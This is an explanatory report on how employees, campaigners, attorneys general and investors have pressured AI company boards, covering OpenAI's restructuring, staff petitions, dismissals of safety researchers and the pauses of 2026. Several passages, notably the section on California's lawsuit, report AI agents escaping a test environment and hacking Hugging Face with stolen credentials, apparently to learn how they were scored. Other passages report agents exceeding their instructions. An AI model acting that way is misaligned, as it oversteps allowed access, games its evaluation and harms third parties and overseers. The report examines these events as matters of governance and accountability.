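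Google's staff won again the following spring. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. On 4 April Google closed the whole council rather than remove only James. Executives evidently found it easier to abolish the council than to argue about its members, though little was lost because it had no power over products.

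In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post, where they cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead.

Google could change the pledge because it was a management policy. No customer, regulator or employee had a contractual right to enforce it, and nobody outside the company had to approve a change. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is different because a public official is a party to it.

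The staff's bargaining power had also faded. Engineers won the pledge in 2018 because Google feared losing them, but a threat to leave works only while people are willing to act on it. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their own limits on military use, so an engineer who objected had fewer places to go. Defence work had also become more valuable, so keeping the pledge meant giving up more revenue. Google cited only competition as its reason for dropping the pledge, and it is hard to tell how much the staff's weaker position mattered. The pledge still lasted almost seven years, even though nobody could enforce it.

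### The dispute over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It backs candidates who favour the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025, and the group said another $25 million would follow in 2026.

Many OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. An employee told Transformer that, at a tense meeting in May 2026 with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, staff pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the group (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). It is unclear how many took part. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a blog post on 1 June, before it was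 published. The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), states that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". According to the company, the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, OpenAI had never given money to a super PAC, and it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations.

Some staff welcomed the statement, but it left out details, including Lehane's advice on setting up the super PAC. A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group called Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had paid for anything. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, the same confusion the staff were complaining about.

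About ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the "distraction" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only in the autumn, when *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarised reports by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which a group of OpenAI employees had promised more than $200,000, credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

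The evidence that staff caused the blog post is fairly good, because the post appeared within weeks of the meeting and gave them the clarification they had requested. But reporters were asking Lehane the same questions at the time. The evidence that staff affected the donation is weaker. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million from the Brockmans by the end of March, so it was already overdue by the May meeting. The Brockmans may have been reacting to earlier complaints or had their own doubts, since Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

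OpenAI also dropped its support for an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability, and endorsed a stricter bill, after employees expressed disappointment with its position. The reversal probably mattered more than the donation, since Leading the Future had received $50 million from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and could carry on without Brockman.

OpenAI's board does not appear in any of these accounts. The Brockmans were spending their own money, and managers can publish a blog post or endorse a bill without a board vote. Directors could still have asked whether the president's political spending was harming the company, but it is unclear whether they did.

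### What the Pacing the Frontier petition asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the technology could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

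The petition's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later if necessary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not calling for a pause. They asked nothing of their employers or of any board.

The petition had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later reached 1,171. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of them, according to the three safety researchers the company dismissed that autumn. Nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the 2023 letter against the board. The 394 were a much smaller share of a company that now employed thousands, but they included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Signatories from Anthropic included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders.

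OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition on social media, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026). OpenAI said cautiously that the world might have to control the pace of AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to take part in work led by the US government. Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the idea the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Other critics suspected that former front-runners had fallen behind and wanted to use regulation to change the rules.

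The petition put pressure on governments, with management's approval. So many executives signed it that it can hardly count as pressure from staff on management. The signatories said they appealed to governments rather than their employers because competition stops each company from slowing down alone.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each race or slow down, and each board scores the result for its own mission. Each scores 70 if both slow down and 40 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 20 because it loses its lead, and its rival scores 80. Racing is the better choice for each board whatever the other does, since 80 beats 70 and 40 beats 20. If both are racing, employees who persuaded only their own board to slow down would lower its score from 40 to 20, while an agreement that bound both companies would raise each score to 70.

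The example's weakness is that it treats slowing down as all or nothing. Delaying a few weeks to fix a security problem sets a company back far less than giving up the lead, and a board might reasonably choose to do so on its own. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the petition but added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

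### The pauses and delays of late 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work at least twice in the months around the petition. On 18 August it said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its monitoring, alignment and security had to keep ahead of the risks from more capable models (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If that is right, the halt may have begun before the petition went online.

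By 11 September, Altman had told staff at a meeting that he was open to a pause coordinated with competitors. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) linked this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and OpenAI's security disclosures. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

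OpenAI's incident report links the second pause to the escape of a research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The timing of the announcement misleadingly suggests another cause. OpenAI said on Friday 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

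Three days after that announcement, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company worried that it would do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Staff influence is better documented here than in any of the other pauses and delays, and it came through the researchers' paid work rather than through protest. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, which may have affected when OpenAI announced the delay. The Safety and Security Committee could have ordered the delay, but OpenAI's explanation came from a manager, and it is unclear whether the committee took part.

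On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain it. Amodei described the six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

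Amodei has an interest in making the delay look principled, but his denial is specific, and a false one would be risky for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The denial does not rule out influence from staff, customers or politicians, but Amodei had signed the July petition himself, so it makes little sense to say the petition forced him to delay. He wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, which leaves the role of Anthropic's board unclear.

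On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The petitioners had wanted something close to this, but had asked a government to lead. In the four months since July, there had been two pauses, a postponed model and a good deal of political attention, and the order of events does not establish which of these mattered.

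### The dismissed researchers' letter

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

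OpenAI said that the dismissed researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but they are also a common precaution. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors in a similar way.

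The three denied leaking anything. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

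Part of the dispute is about which rules applied. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". If so, a researcher could have acted reasonably in August and still have broken the rules as managers understood them in October. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

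They addressed their letter, published on 8 October, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, and to avoid developments that make it harder to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, but did not ask for their jobs back.

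It is unclear whether the committee replied. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The agreements partly met the first demand, but Altman had promised such access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so OpenAI might have signed them without the letter.

The letter also shows that employees and directors sometimes talk. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable "in coordination and discussion with board members", as well as with senior executives. They had also heard rumours that someone had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI never put that accusation to them. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three, colleagues who cannot see those grounds may conclude that contact with directors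 is dangerous. In the earlier example of the ten workers, that would raise everyone's threshold for signing, and a board could mistake the resulting silence for agreement.

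## Campaigners, courts and state attorneys general

Campaigners have less direct power over an AI company than its staff do, because they have no labour to withdraw. They can publish letters and attract news coverage, but a board that expects the criticism to fade can wait. They have more influence when the board wants something that a public official can obstruct. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its legal structure, but the attorneys general of Delaware, whose law governs its nonprofit, and California, where it operates, could ask a court to stop it. The board dropped the central part of its plan.

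### How an official gives criticism force

Most people who think a charity has betrayed its mission cannot sue it. Courts usually leave such cases to the charity's directors and the attorney general, since otherwise anyone who disliked a charity could tie it up in litigation. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that holds assets in the state, even if it is incorporated elsewhere.

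Campaigners can change a board's decision without persuading any director, by making an official more likely to act. In an example with invented numbers, a board values a restructuring at 100 and a compromise at 80. If an attorney general sues, the board has an even chance of winning and otherwise has to accept the compromise, and the delay would reduce the value of either outcome by 20. The expected value of being sued is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 − 20 = 70, which is less than the 80 the board would get by compromising at the start.

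Suppose the board puts the chance of a lawsuit at 50%. Going ahead is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85, so the board should go ahead. If a campaign raises that chance to 75%, the value falls to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 70 = 77.5, and the board should compromise.

As in the earlier example of a lawsuit, the pressure comes more from the cost of the case than from the risk of losing it. Delay was very expensive for OpenAI because SoftBank, the Japanese company leading its 2025 funding round, could cut its investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. An attorney general could therefore do serious damage just by taking a long time over a review.

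### The plan to reduce the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written after the dispute by a group of campaigners and a former employee, says the nonprofit would have owned shares but had no more say than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise the capital that advanced AI requires.

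The plan also put a price on what the nonprofit would give up. Until then, OpenAI had capped investors' returns and reserved any profit above the caps for the nonprofit. That profit could have been enormous if OpenAI built AGI. In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the conversion. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was also investigating.

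### Letters to the officials

The campaigners wrote mainly to the attorneys general. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Bonta in January 2024 to examine whether OpenAI was still behaving like a charity. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent him a 29-page petition. It accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from a promised public good, according to *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and the Not For Private Gain group published an open letter to both attorneys general. Its signatories included former OpenAI staff, law professors and the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

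The critics wanted different things. Many of the California charities cared about the nonprofit's assets and its independence from the business. They could point to the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer and state regulators made it endow two health foundations with about $3 billion. Not For Private Gain mainly called for the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI. These aims conflict to some extent, because a nonprofit that sells control can demand more money than one that keeps it.

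OpenAI (2025) answered the petition in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. It denied any breach of its legal obligations and wrote that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It also pointed out that Musk was making some of the same arguments in court. By then the board had given the critics the result they wanted on control, but OpenAI still rejected their view of the law.

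### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Bret Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was not for sale and accused Musk of trying to disrupt a competitor. Musk's lawyers had told a court he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped the conversion and preserved the charity's mission.

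The rejection is weak evidence that the board could resist pressure, because almost everyone around the directors wanted them to refuse the rival's bid. OpenAI's executives opposed it, and so did its main investors, who had backed the company under Sam Altman.

The bid may have had more influence on the price of the restructuring. Charity directors don't have to accept the highest offer if a sale would harm the mission. But these directors were already planning to give up control, and they now had to explain why the nonprofit should accept much less than an outsider had offered. OpenAI was raising money at a reported valuation of $340 billion. Musk's offer was about 29% of that, and the reported $30 billion stake was about 9%. The nonprofit eventually received 26% and kept the power to appoint directors. The comparison is rough because Musk was bidding for control as well as a share of future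 profits.

Musk's bid also gave OpenAI's leaders a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's control would protect them from large shareholders but do little for the public.

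### The board changes course

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI would still turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' returns. It said the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

The campaigners were not satisfied, because OpenAI hadn't explained what "control" would mean, and a nonprofit that once managed the whole business might now only choose the people who managed it. Not For Private Gain sent the officials a second letter a week later. The officials negotiated with OpenAI for more than five months, and in September they also wrote to the company about reports that its chatbot had contributed to users' deaths.

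Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum of understanding (MoU) on 27 October, and the next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection. The two documents impose similar conditions. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta would not object to the restructuring provided that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. The table compares the campaigners' main concerns with the original plan and the final terms.

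| Campaigners' concern | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | Yes for safety and security; elsewhere directors may balance the two |
| Nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints all directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release, but it no longer manages the business |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Hardly at all | Regular meetings, 21 days' notice of major changes and enforcement in court |
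| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Required, but the business's own board decides who qualifies |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project close to AGI and assist it | Not mentioned | The business must publish the charter containing this promise and use its principles |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No cap; the nonprofit gets a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold within 15 years |
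| Public can follow progress on the mission | No requirement | Public reports at least once a year |

Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offered stronger protections than the earlier proposals. Not For Private Gain also called it a substantial improvement, but still argued that any such restructuring went against the charity's mission.

The rule on safety decisions was probably the campaigners' largest gain. When directors of the business vote on a safety question, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing required of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation. The rule's effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict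 with its mission.

The nonprofit's power over the board is also not exclusive, because shareholders can remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That percentage could fall if OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes the nonprofit's stake.

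The MoU also does not make the arrangement permanent. The nonprofit's powers depend on a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. The board would have to notify the attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, and he could then go to court. Investors who want the nonprofit to surrender its powers therefore still have a reason to press the board, although they know the attorney general would have time to intervene.

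The financial terms could also affect directors' judgement. The right to extra shares is worth something only if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed, even when its safety committee was deciding whether to release a model.

### How much the campaign mattered

Everyone involved has an interest in how credit for the May reversal is shared. Jennings's office attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI also credited civic leaders, which made the decision look more like a response to the public and less like a concession to a regulator. Not For Private Gain thanked the officials, its signatories and its allies.

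Much of the outcome follows from the officials' ordinary duties. Jennings said that from the start she had wanted to protect the mission, keep the nonprofit in control and get it a fair deal. A charity regulator would probably raise these points in any conversion this large. Her review began six months before the main open letters, so the letters did not cause it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, October 2025), Bonta said his investigation had lasted "the last year and a half". Taken literally, that means it began in spring 2024, a few months after Public Citizen's letter. The letter might have prompted him, though Altman's dismissal had already drawn attention to OpenAI's structure.

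The campaign's influence is most believable in specific details, such as the inclusion of OpenAI's charter. The December plan did not mention the charter, but Not For Private Gain asked for its promise to stop competing and assist, and the officials insisted that the charter be included. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. The officials could have read the charter on their own, but former employees could tell them which parts had mattered inside OpenAI and which the company might quietly drop.

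The campaigners won few of the concessions that would have cost investors the most. OpenAI's profit caps disappeared, and its nonprofit lost its special claim to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain itself acknowledged that such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI had leverage over the officials too. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed, though the company said it had no such plans. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued. The MoU commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, and Bonta listed that commitment among his achievements. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* described "a heavy lobbying campaign" before his decision.

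The officials' power was probably necessary, because without it the board could have ignored the letters and gone ahead, as it had planned to in December. Even without the campaign, the officials would probably have demanded some nonprofit control, but they might have settled for less. A weak agreement became politically riskier for Bonta, an elected official, once charities in his own state were watching. The best evidence on this would be correspondence between OpenAI and the two offices from before 5 May, particularly if it showed which terms the officials demanded first and whether they cited the letters.

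### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI put pressure on its critics as well. In April 2025 it countersued Musk, claiming that he was deliberately trying to slow it down for his own benefit. Parties to an American lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, legally requiring them to hand over documents. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain statement.

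In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August to serve him with legal papers. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

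Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that sided with Musk, and Kwon called such subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly disagreed with the company, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

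Kwon's defence is reasonable about Musk. Encode had chosen to enter the case, and proof that Musk was secretly funding an apparently independent campaign would have supported OpenAI's claim against him. But the defence does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. Answering a broad subpoena also takes weeks and requires legal fees that a group with three employees can hardly afford, whether or not anyone intends it as punishment.

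The best-known subpoena recipients kept speaking out. Calvin signed the November 2025 statement on the restructuring, as did two lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It is harder to find out whether other groups decided not to speak. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors approved the subpoenas or knew about them in advance.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk wanted more from the courts than the attorneys general had obtained. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and asked the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Reversing the restructuring would have undone a transaction that the board had approved and two attorneys general had accepted.

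On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, usually counted from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. Musk first sued in February 2024, years after OpenAI had created its for-profit arm. A court does not need to decide whether a late claim was justified.

The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and whether the nonprofit had received a fair price. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. One of Microsoft's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission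 it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had even more money if the board had done its job.

Both could be right, since a charity can be extremely rich and still have sold something too cheaply. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the nonprofit's right to extra shares, so outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair. The attorneys general had better access. Jennings had Moelis's analysis, and Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

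Musk's defeat does not stop an attorney general from suing. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the MoU reserves Bonta's rights in other disputes. But Bonta would struggle to challenge the restructuring itself unless OpenAI had broken its promises or misled him.

### The first year of the agreement

The attorneys general had their greatest leverage before they approved the restructuring, because OpenAI needed them to finish their reviews and every month of delay put investment at risk. After October 2025 they had no transaction left to delay. If they now object to something OpenAI does, they have to complain in private or sue.

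In May 2026 critics wrote to Bonta that OpenAI's board structure did not do enough to protect independent oversight. Two months later OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the business's board. The MoU required at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring.

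The OpenAI Foundation met this condition on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He had helped develop a widely used method for training AI models on human feedback, worked at OpenAI, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

Christiano was at least as worried as OpenAI's critics. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that rapid AI progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and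 results".

The appointment came amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). A day earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest against what he considered irresponsible AI development. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the MoU, critics accused the Foundation of doing the bare minimum at the last minute.

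The Foundation could have met the deadline more easily by having one of its existing directors leave the business's board. Instead it chose a new director with expertise in safety, which Not For Private Gain had asked for in November 2025. Public criticism may have influenced who filled the seat that the attorneys general had created.

Christiano's appointment did little to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the business's board too. The Foundation's directors are supposed to remove the business's directors when they neglect the mission, but most of them would have to remove themselves. The MoU requires yearly training on the directors' separate duties, which may help a conscientious director notice a conflict but doesn't give anyone else the power to resolve it.

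Directors' ties to other companies add to the problem. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the MoU OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is a partner of OpenAI. These ties show why Not For Private Gain objected to letting the business's board decide which of its members are independent, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

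The critics judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They were harsher on safety, complaining that OpenAI had removed the word from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years. But they overstated their case when they wrote that the MoU requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The MoU instead requires the business to provide whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably requests, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement, so the board can get the committee more people if it has too few.

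OpenAI says it is building up the nonprofit and taking safety seriously. In an update on the Foundation, it named a chief financial officer and a director of operations, though the board was still looking for an executive director. After the July break-in, the company urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law, including by requiring independent audits. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms remained voluntary.

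### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The broadcaster KQED reported that the agents reasoned Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, but the evaluation group METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI says it learned that its agents were responsible only when Hugging Face contacted it.

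Officials in other states reacted before California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. On 3 August Iowa's attorney general announced a letter from a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Bonta was investigating by early September.

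Bonta sued on 16 November, naming both the OpenAI Foundation and the business. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

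Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The MoU entitles his office to meet senior managers every quarter and to receive timely information about the company's operations. If his account is accurate, the MoU has not given him the insight into OpenAI that he expected.

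An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta still has to prove his allegations, and OpenAI's later improvements do not show whether its precautions in July were adequate.

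The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply whether or not OpenAI is a charity. Bonta could bring similar claims against Anthropic or Google, whose boards have made no agreement with him. Campaigners are already trying to bring such claims. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups, including Public Citizen, accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX of developing systems they cannot control. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the Not For Private Gain statement, is one of their lawyers. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, but Bonta does not.

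The lawsuit also tests the MoU's main safeguard, the Safety and Security Committee. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, but its best-known power is to halt a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models OpenAI had not released. A court order on testing could apply before release, and the directors would have to obey it whatever staff or investors wanted. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had become public by early December.

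## Shareholders, investors and stock market listings

Unlike an attorney general, who acts for the public, shareholders act for themselves, and at most companies they can vote the directors out. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cannot, because the founders hold more than half the votes. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a similar arrangement. Outside shareholders at these companies have to persuade the founders, embarrass the directors, sue, or sell their shares.

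### How owners press a board

Large investors usually start with a private conversation. Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed 143 institutional investors for *Behind the Scenes* (2016). In the previous five years, 63% had discussed a concern directly with a company's managers, and 45% had spoken to directors without managers present. These talks leave no public record, so outsiders probably underestimate their influence.

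If talks fail, investors can vote against directors. A nominee to Alphabet's board who does not win a majority must offer to resign, and a board committee then reviews the offer. Investors can also announce their votes in advance to attract attention. Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would vote against keeping Satya Nadella as chairman.

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that shareholders put to a vote at the annual meeting, and it usually does not bind the board. Under federal rules, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can file one, so church pension funds and small advocacy groups often do.

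Investors who see a problem at a company can also sell their shares. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and cuts the value of the shares it pays its staff. But an investor who sells gives up their vote, and the buyer may care less about the problem.

### What founder control does to a vote

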